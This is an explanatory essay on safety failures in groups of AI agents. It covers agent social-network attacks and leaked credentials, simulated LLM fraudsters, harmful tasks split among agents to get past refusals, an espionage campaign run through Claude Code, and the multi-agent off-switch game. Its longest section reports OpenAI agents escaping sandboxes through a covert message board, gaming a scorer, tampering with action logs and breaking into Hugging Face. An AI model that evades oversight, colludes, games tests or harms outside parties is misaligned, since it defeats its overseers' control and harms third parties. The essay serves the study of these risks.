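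Li classed values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

The method probably misses many agents that nobody was prompting. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random half the time will have a value of about 0.7, which Li's test classes as unclear. To get below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. A single long gap, such as a site outage, can push a regular agent above 1 unless the analyst removes the gap. Regular timing also doesn't prove that an agent chose its own words, since a person can put a script on a timer.

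Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which the site reset the agents' credentials. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, which Li took as a sign that people had returned first. But to explain a high share of regular accounts between 3 and 6 February, Li suggested that scheduled agents needed no manual changes and resumed before people did. These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown only weakly supports the classification.

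None of the six famous themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent, but Li could classify the timing of only four of the originators. If themes started with agents at random, there would be about a 50% chance that none of those four belonged to the 15.3% of agents that were clearly autonomous. Other evidence for human direction is more specific. The site's own instructions to agents included the phrase "my human". Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were often involved.

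Owners also direct agents without prompting each post. 10a Labs notes that owners write files setting out an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and the agent may then post and reply for weeks. An agent that promotes a scam on schedule may be doing what its owner intended. Who thought of the scam makes no difference to an agent reading it, but researchers can't treat the post as evidence that agents left to themselves tend to commit fraud.

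### From hostile posts to actual harm

A hostile post harms an agent or its owner only if an agent reads it and acts on it, or if it misleads someone in another way. 10a Labs measured how much hostile material agents could encounter, but says it did not try to measure how many systems the posts compromised.

Zhang and colleagues came closer by examining replies to attack posts. They classed 4.9% as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, such as warnings to others. Another 17.0% discussed the attack as a philosophical idea. Even the compliant replies don't establish a success rate, because agents may not do what they agreed to, and others may follow an instruction without replying. Some of the replies may also have come from accounts that the attacker controlled.

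Leaked credentials are better evidence of exposure. In content from 101 agents, Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys, which programs use like passwords to access online services. Brach and colleagues also found keys, passwords and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases in public posts. Keyword searches can't show whether these credentials worked or whether anyone used them.

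The most serious exposure that researchers confirmed was the site's own open database, which Wiz found. It contained login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages, some of which included keys to other services. An intruder could have taken over any agent or changed its posts. Posts written or changed this way would have been more convincing than posts from many false accounts, because they would have appeared under names readers already trusted. The site closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

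Moltbook posts could also affect models trained on them. Brach and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the posts, and its score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21.4%, so most of the drop was not specific to text written by agents. The researchers describe Moltbook as more of a "harmless slopocalypse" than a catastrophe, though they warn of less likely but more serious risks from agents' access to tools.

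### A simulated team of fraudsters

Unlike the Moltbook data, a simulation can record whether a victim loses money. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) put 100 ordinary agents and ten fraudsters on a simulated social network. The fraudsters were told to deceive as many agents as possible into transferring money. Their only tools were posts, comments, likes and private messages. Their opening posts covered 28 kinds of fraud, including false investments, jobs and charities. The ordinary agents had varied ages and personalities and ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, a model from 2024.

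When the fraudsters ran on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they defrauded 41% of the ordinary agents. When Ren and colleagues stopped the fraudsters from sharing information and planning in private, that figure fell to 17%, and the success rate of their private conversations with victims fell from 60.2% to 35.0%. One person who controls ten accounts can coordinate them in the same way without a secret channel. In *COLOSSEUM*, by contrast, a private channel alone had no detectable effect on what agents did, but those agents had not been told to work against their team.

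The fraudsters' success depended on public activity as well as persuasion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 64.0% of its private conversations, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, but defrauded only 17% of the ordinary agents. DeepSeek-R1 reached more victims because its agents were much more active in public. They wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 for GPT-4o, and sometimes commented on each other's posts. Because the network favoured recent activity, these comments kept the fraudulent posts in view. A victim who asks a second account for advice may also be asking an accomplice. When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1, 41% of the agents they contacted privately dealt with at least two of them, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3.

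Almost none of the models refused to take part. Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cautious of the others, refused only 0.3% of the time. These models are now old, so newer ones might refuse more often or deceive more effectively.

The model the victims ran on mattered at least as much. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of agents on the standard Qwen model, 4% on a larger Qwen model and 1% on DeepSeek-V3 itself. The fraudsters' share of the population mattered too. Ten fraudsters defrauded 12% of 100 ordinary agents (12 victims), 7.5% of 200 (15 victims) and 1.4% of 500 (7 victims). Doubling the number of ordinary agents from 100 to 200 therefore lowered the percentage defrauded but not the number of victims. With 500 ordinary agents, the fraudsters' private conversations also succeeded less often.

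Ren and colleagues then tested three responses against the DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters.

| Response | Ordinary agents defrauded |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Warning labels on fraudulent posts and in private chats | 10% |
| A monitoring model that removed suspicious accounts | 3% |
| Every ordinary agent warned others about fraud | 2% |

The benefit of the labels is uncertain, because the paper also reports figures of 11% and 12% for DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters in apparently the same conditions with no response. With the labels, the success rate of private conversations rose from 45.8% to 50.0%. Ren and colleagues interpret this as fraudsters adapting, but 45.8% is consistent with 11 successes in 24 conversations, so one or two conversations could account for the rise.

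Removing accounts worked well partly because the simulated fraudsters couldn't open new ones. On a site where registration is free, an operator could replace a removed account immediately. Ren's fraudsters also didn't try to forge shared warnings. A dishonest dealer with twenty accounts could use them to accuse an honest rival of fraud, and agents that had learned to trust such warnings would avoid the rival.

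## Does dividing a task among agents weaken its safeguards?

The fraudsters in Ren's simulation all knew what they were working on. An agent that sees only one part of a job can also help with something harmful without recognising it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model can refuse only those it recognises as harmful. Typing text into a web form is harmful in only a few jobs, and an agent that receives only that step can't tell whether its job is one of them. Agents that are safe when tested alone may therefore not form a safe group, which is known as the problem of composition.

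Suppose an agent refuses a harmful request 75% of the time when it sees the whole request, but has only a 10% chance of noticing something wrong when it sees one of five parts. If five agents each see a different part, judge independently, and can each stop the work, the chance of a refusal is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all five see the whole request, the chance rises to 99.9%. Copies of one model would do worse because they tend to fail together. Adding agents can therefore weaken or strengthen a safeguard, depending on what each agent sees and whether one refusal is enough to stop the work.

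### One request, thirteen arrangements

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, measured this with three existing sets of harmful tasks: 100 for agents that use a web browser, 160 for agents that write code and 44 for agents that operate a desktop computer. The attacker was a user who asked for something harmful but could not alter the models or the software. The researchers also gave the agents ordinary tasks to see whether safer arrangements were less useful.

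They compared 13 arrangements. One was a single agent with all the tools. Six were stars, in which an orchestrator received the request and instructed either one executor or two to four specialists, each with only some of the tools. Two had no orchestrator and linked four specialists, one in a chain and the other in a mesh, where any agent can hand work to any other. The last four gave the agents in a star or a mesh access to their own earlier reasoning, or to everyone's reasoning and actions.

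Each attempt ended in one of four ways:

- planning refusal, where the system turned the request down at the outset;
- execution refusal, where an agent refused after receiving its part;
- harmful action, where the agents took at least one harmful step but didn't finish;
- harmful task, where they achieved what the user wanted.

The main tests used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows how often it completed the harmful task.

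| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| One executor, given a general goal | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| One executor, given a detailed plan | 5% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| One executor, instructed step by step | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
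| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

In the browser, the number of completed harmful tasks fell from ten to five when the work was handed to one executor. That drop could be chance, but planning refusals also rose from 75% to 94% when the executor received a general goal. With two specialists, planning refusals fell to 40% and the share of harmful tasks completed rose to 38%.

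A lack of context can't fully explain this, because the orchestrator saw the whole request in every case and still refused far less often when it had specialists to direct. The specialists saw only the instructions the orchestrator sent them, and they refused two of the 60 requests that got past it. Hagag and colleagues describe a gap in responsibility, in which the orchestrator divides the task without assessing its safety and the specialists know too little to assess it. The orchestrator's standing instructions also changed with the arrangement of agents, so their wording may have contributed, although none of them mentioned safety.

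In the code tests, every team completed more harmful tasks than the single agent did. The worst was the chain, in which agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in that order. Its planning refusal rate was only 8.1%, compared with 84.4% for the single agent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this familiar routine made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. Specialists caught more harmful requests in the code tests than in the browser tests. In the team of two, they refused about 42% of the requests that the orchestrator let through, probably because a description of a program reveals more about its purpose than an instruction to click a button.

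The desktop results are much weaker evidence. There were only 44 tasks, so the rise from 4.5% to 15.9% means a change from two tasks to seven. GPT-4o could also barely use the desktop. It completed one of 50 ordinary tasks as a single agent and none in any team, so some of the harmful tasks probably failed because it lacked the skill to do them.

### Why no arrangement was safest everywhere

The star was the riskiest layout for four specialists in the browser but the least risky in the other two settings. In the browser, the mesh completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent. Hagag and colleagues think this was because each agent in the mesh could see the overall goal and refuse it. But the mesh completed the fewest ordinary browser tasks, 81%, and in the code tests it completed twice as many harmful tasks as the single agent.

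Sharing memory, which let each agent see the others' reasoning and actions, had small and inconsistent effects on safety. In the code tests, harmful completions rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star and fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. The clearest deterioration the researchers report was in the desktop mesh, from six tasks to eight. Any of these changes could be due to chance. Shared memory did make the browser mesh more useful, raising its score on ordinary tasks from 81% to 97.6% while harmful completions stayed almost the same (7% and 8%).

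The choice of model mattered more than any of this. The next table gives completed harmful tasks in the browser for all six models.

| Model | Single agent | One executor, general goal | Two specialists | Highest of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 21% | 40% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 5% | 38% | 38% |
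| Llama 70B | 27% | 29% | 42% | 45% |

Dividing the work had little effect on models that nearly always refused when working alone. It had a large effect on the others, though not always in the same direction. Using a single executor appeared to make GPT-4o safer but more than doubled Qwen's harmful completions. When tested alone, GPT-4o and Qwen had almost the same score, and Claude Sonnet 4 had only a few fewer failures. Using two specialists raised the scores of GPT-4o and Qwen by about 30 points, but Sonnet's by only six. A modest difference between models tested alone can therefore become a large one in a team.

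Strong safety results in one setting didn't carry over to another either. In the code tests, GPT-5.4 completed at most 1.2% of harmful tasks in any arrangement. On the desktop it completed 11.4% alone and 15.9% with one executor, both times more than GPT-4o. It was also much better than GPT-4o at using a desktop, completing 42% of the ordinary tasks alone, so a harmful request it failed to refuse was more likely to succeed.

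Hagag and colleagues stress that teams of specialists became both more capable and more vulnerable. The gain in capability was tiny, though. Specialists completed 40 or 41 of 42 ordinary browser tasks instead of 39, and they did worse at ordinary work in the code tests. Still, a developer who tested only ordinary browser tasks would have seen nothing wrong with the team that completed 38% of the harmful ones. The study didn't test monitoring agents or other added safeguards, or attacks by outsiders, such as prompt injection.

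### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers ran groups of agents on Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and gave them tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. They also lied to Claude about the purpose of the work.

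Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations: moving from reconnaissance to an active attack, using stolen credentials, and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The agents' unreliability hindered the attackers. Claude often overstated its findings, sometimes reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying victims.

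Several outside experts doubted the 80% to 90% figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa called the operation a hybrid and considered it closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial and the novelty was the AI's role in coordinating them.

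Others objected that they couldn't check the account. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders look for the same intruder. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, asked how often people had intervened and which tasks AI had really accelerated. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with partners.

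Klein also told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed the agents, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. The percentage of the work attributed to the agents therefore depends on whether this preparation is counted. He estimated that the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without the agents.

The dispute over how autonomous the agents were matters less for the problem of composition, because agents built on a model trained to refuse such work still did much of it in pieces. But we can't tell from this case how much dividing the work contributed, because the attackers also lied about their purpose and Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused. Hagag's experiment provides the missing comparison by also giving the same requests to a single agent. Anderson adds that dividing a task can defeat monitoring as well as refusals, citing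 work by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that examined one agent's record at a time missed attacks spread across several agents.

### Worse conduct without a malicious user

Safeguards can weaken even when nobody tries to bypass them. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members had different roles and a common goal. Most of the tests used Claude Opus 4.1.

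In ten scenarios based on US enforcement actions, a consultancy of agents wrote a proposal for a business client. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and raise its profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In two other tasks, a team of agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles and earned more views if it chose false ones. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

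A language model scored the consultancies' proposals for business value and for ethics, measured as adherence to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams averaged 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but this accounted for only about 22% of the ethics gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also rated the single agents' proposals higher on ethics, at 0.72 compared with 0.38 for the teams.

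Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the transcripts. First, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow roles, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part of the work. Second, the concerns had little effect. Other agents ignored the emails that raised them and then stopped writing to the senders. In the calculation about five agents, any of them could stop the work, but in these consultancies a refusal often removed only one contributor.

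Review by another agent didn't reliably help either. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents. For the software tasks, the score was based on the share of false articles recommended or sepsis cases missed. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between teams and single agents mostly disappeared in two of the three settings.

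| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

With the newer model, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount on news recommendations, so the gap between them remained. In the consultancy, the teams' advantage in business advice shrank from 0.55 to 0.06, and their ethical shortfall shrank too. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from the teams' willingness to propose things that a single agent wouldn't.

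The researchers found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made its teams ineffective. Varying the size and structure of 90 consultancies made little difference, whereas layout made a large difference in Hagag's tests. But the two studies measured different things, since Hagag's agents received openly harmful requests and Shen's received legitimate requests that invited harmful answers.

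### Agents that would wait alone but not together

Human approval is another safeguard that can fail in a group of agents. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) gives a reason why an agent might choose to be corrigible. If it is unsure what a person wants, it gets useful information by asking first.

Suppose an agent thinks an action is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10. Acting at once gains 0 on average. If the agent first asks a person who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, and the average gain is 5, so the agent asks. But suppose the agent is 95% sure that the action is good, and the person decides wrongly 10% of the time. Acting at once then gains 9 on average, compared with 8.5 for asking, so the agent acts without asking.

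*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that would each wait for a person's decision when alone may not wait when together. If an agent's estimate of the gain from acting follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits only if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), where β measures how erratic the person's decisions are. In the paper's main example, σ and β are both 1, so an agent waits if it expects a gain or loss of no more than 0.5.

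Two agents with the same human manager each control one advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. If the other campaign were off, either agent would ask the manager, because 0.48 is below 0.5. The table gives the results agents 1 and 2 expect, in that order, when neither campaign is off.

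| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. The only Nash equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch, although both expect a better result if they both wait. If only one agent waits, the manager runs only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. The waiting agent can prevent this by launching its own campaign.

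The result doesn't depend on 0.48 being close to the limit. An agent's choice depends on how much its own campaign adds when the other is already running. Applying the formula to that amount shows that both launching remains an equilibrium whenever each agent expects its own campaign to gain more than 0.3 and the other's to lose the same amount. An agent acting alone would wait if it expected a gain between 0.3 and 0.5.

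The problem disappears if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values. One agent's choice then adds the same amount to each of the other's options, so it can't change which option is best. Agrawal and colleagues proved that, in this case, any number of agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible as a group. But even a fixed bonus for running both campaigns can break this guarantee.

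In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the idea with two countries whose agents detect the same cyber threat. Each country gets 6 if both agents wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent does best by matching the other's choice, as in the stag hunt, and should wait if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is more than one-third. Whether a group like this stays under human control therefore depends on what the agents expect of each other.

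These proofs concern idealised agents, and the paper includes no tests of language models. The agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate and never revise their beliefs. The advertising example depends heavily on the last assumption, because each agent knows that the other disagrees about both campaigns but ignores the disagreement. If they averaged their estimates and remained as uncertain as before, they would expect both campaigns to break even, and both would wait. Letting them talk might lead to this, but an agent that wanted its own campaign to run would then have a reason to exaggerate.

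## How did AI agents meant to work alone come to act as a group?

The agents in the off-switch game knew about each other from the start. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate environments, intending to keep them from contacting each other. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages anyway. About 700 of those then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

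Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

### Notes in a software store

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments with little or no direct access to the internet. When an agent needed a software package, it fetched a copy from Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI ran for this purpose. Many agents used the same login, and each could see traces of what the others had fetched.

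On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and saved a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. The shared login allowed them to save files, so they didn't need to break into anything. By 26 May, agents had used information from the notes to reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory.

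OpenAI missed several warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents sent so many requests that Artifactory stopped working. While restoring it, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders directing incident response still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

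### A message board for impossible tasks

The tests that resumed included ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw doesn't provide a way in, which unintentionally makes those tasks impossible.

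Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using Artifactory, so it left them a request for ideas. This started a message board that grew much faster than one some agents had started a few hours earlier. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

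The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead, they spent days looking for a general way to get past the check they expected. Like the agents that searched for a nonexistent contact list, they had little chance of discovering their mistake. An agent shut down after submitting its answer, so it couldn't tell the others that the flag had worked.

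### A coordinator, owners and volunteers

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same impossible task found the board. It had a much larger budget than the first agent, and the first agent sent it a file of notes and handed over the research. The second agent became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that led back to this coordinator.

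Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier versions, and others tried to learn how the scorer worked. One project aimed to tamper with the records of agents' own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small successful tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

The agents also invented rules for sharing their tools and files. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared after its owner stopped responding. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to the file. It looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier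 plan, then went ahead when nobody answered.

Some experiments could end an agent's run. On 9 July, one agent volunteered to test whether it could force its own machine to reset, and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Later, the coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take such risks. An agent with a very large budget left also agreed to end its run early for an experiment. It reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero" and called the sacrifice "rational", because it had already seen a flag that it hadn't earned and believed that the scorer would fail it anyway.

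Agents didn't always put the group first. One agent had proposed a type of risky experiment and prepared an ambitious version for its own final minutes, but removed it just before submitting. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its result.

### From the board to Hugging Face

On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. It asked whether anyone had a login. The next day, another agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users on the public internet and posted them.

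Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials also found a flaw that made a Hugging Face server disclose internal data. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it on the board, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Several agents then coordinated the others, assigning them to separate parts of the company's systems.

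In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

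Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led staff back to ExploitGym. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

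The alert came eleven days after the new board started and six days after the intrusion ended. That day, agents from outside the first group, running on a different internal model, found keys the group had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access there.

### Why cooperation was cheap

Neither report analyses the incident as a game, but the agents' incentives suggest why they may have cooperated. They were all trying to pass the same scorer, and one agent's pass didn't prevent another's. By contrast, the three Claude agents that each had to rewrite the same backend in a different language had conflicting goals. A cheat that worked for one ExploitGym agent would probably work for many, so an agent lost almost nothing by sharing what it knew. Colluding sellers need the threat of a price war to stop each other from undercutting the agreed price, but these agents had no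 comparable incentive to betray the group.

Agents with impossible tasks also had little to lose. Suppose a risky experiment ends one agent's run but raises the chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points for each of 300 others. Together, the others gain 0.3 passes on average. An agent with a 50% chance of passing gives up 0.5 passes, so it should volunteer only if it values another agent's pass at more than 1.67 times its own. An agent with a 1% chance gives up only 0.01 passes, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than one-thirtieth of its own.

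These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the recruiters, who looked for agents running out of budget and reminded reluctant ones that the scorer would fail them anyway. It also fits the agent that cancelled its own experiment, because that agent was over 90% confident in the method it had used to work out its flag.

But self-interest can't explain all of the agents' behavior. A selfish agent would have worked only on its own task and waited for others to find a general cheat, yet Wijk and colleagues saw no such free-riding. An agent that ends its run for an experiment also gains nothing from the result. The agents must have given some weight to each other's success, or treated requests from other agents as instructions.

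### What made them act as a group?

OpenAI's explanation starts with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent that had to recreate a hidden software library found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. This helps explain why agents looked for a way around their tasks, but not why they acted as a group, since an agent can cheat alone.

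The agents' persistence gave them more time to find each other. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems, and agents that it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. Task difficulty mattered too. The 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. These make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Time alone could explain part of this difference, because an agent that can't finish its task keeps running and has longer to stumble on the board, even if failure doesn't make it more willing to cheat.

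The same figures suggest that the board attracted agents that were already cheating. Many found it while searching Artifactory for a way around their task. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them joined. Because the board's members weren't a typical sample, their conduct can't show what an average agent would do after meeting other agents.

Selection explains the events of 11 July less well. Before an agent confirmed the first serious flaw in Hugging Face's systems, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Within hours, over 90% were. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began also joined, so something must have changed their behaviour after they arrived.

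The agents may have copied each other. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the same rush could have happened without imitation, because the agents were mostly copies of one model with the same aim, and they all received the same news about a promising way in. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

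| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the chance was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents gave reasons connected with passing the test, and far fewer mentioned an assignment or a wish to help. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and stated reasons are weak evidence anyway. Still, the table makes it less likely that most of the agents joined only because another agent told them to.

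The best explanation for why the agents turned to each other is that they had been trained to work as a team. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange messages through an official collaboration tool. It later discovered that, in rare cases during training, agents had improvised other channels when the tool was switched off, and that training had rewarded them for it. In one training run, the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply even though the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat.

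The rebuilding of Artifactory supports the same conclusion. OpenAI erased the old notes on 6 July, but agents had a new board within a day of the tests restarting. According to OpenAI, the research model had trained during the months when the earlier board existed. Erasing the notes did not remove what the model had learned from using them.

It is less clear whether this training also taught agents to obey each other. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate might explain why agents acted on requests from the board, but the investigators had agreed not to study training. One agent asked to risk its run reasoned that it should "obey collective", then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours.

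Deference could also restrain the agents. One found that it could send email from a computer the group had broken into, and it considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the board first, and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Such restraint was rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues describe only one that refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

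An experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers could give copies of one model the same impossible tasks and show some an empty board, some a board whose members cheat, and some a board whose members refuse to cheat. If the copies behaved much the same in all three cases, imitation would matter little. Repeating the test with a model that had no training in teamwork would show how much that training contributed. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such tests on the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

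### Two reports with different blind spots

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Its own systems, training runs and millions of records of model behaviour | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million entries from the board and conversations with nine researchers |
| Period | April to July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July 2026, mostly from 7 July |
| Training of the models | Covered | Outside the agreed scope |
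| Safeguards and OpenAI's response | Covered | Outside the agreed scope |
| Control over what appeared | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The outside investigators worked without payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They say they marked in the text everything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. One marked gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, the information that would help most in judging the teamwork explanation. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from agents' reasoning. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

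Their other weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so people could check only a small part. Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change as a routine test. The count of 700 attackers also depends on Sol's classifications, whereas the number of messages comes more directly from the board's files.

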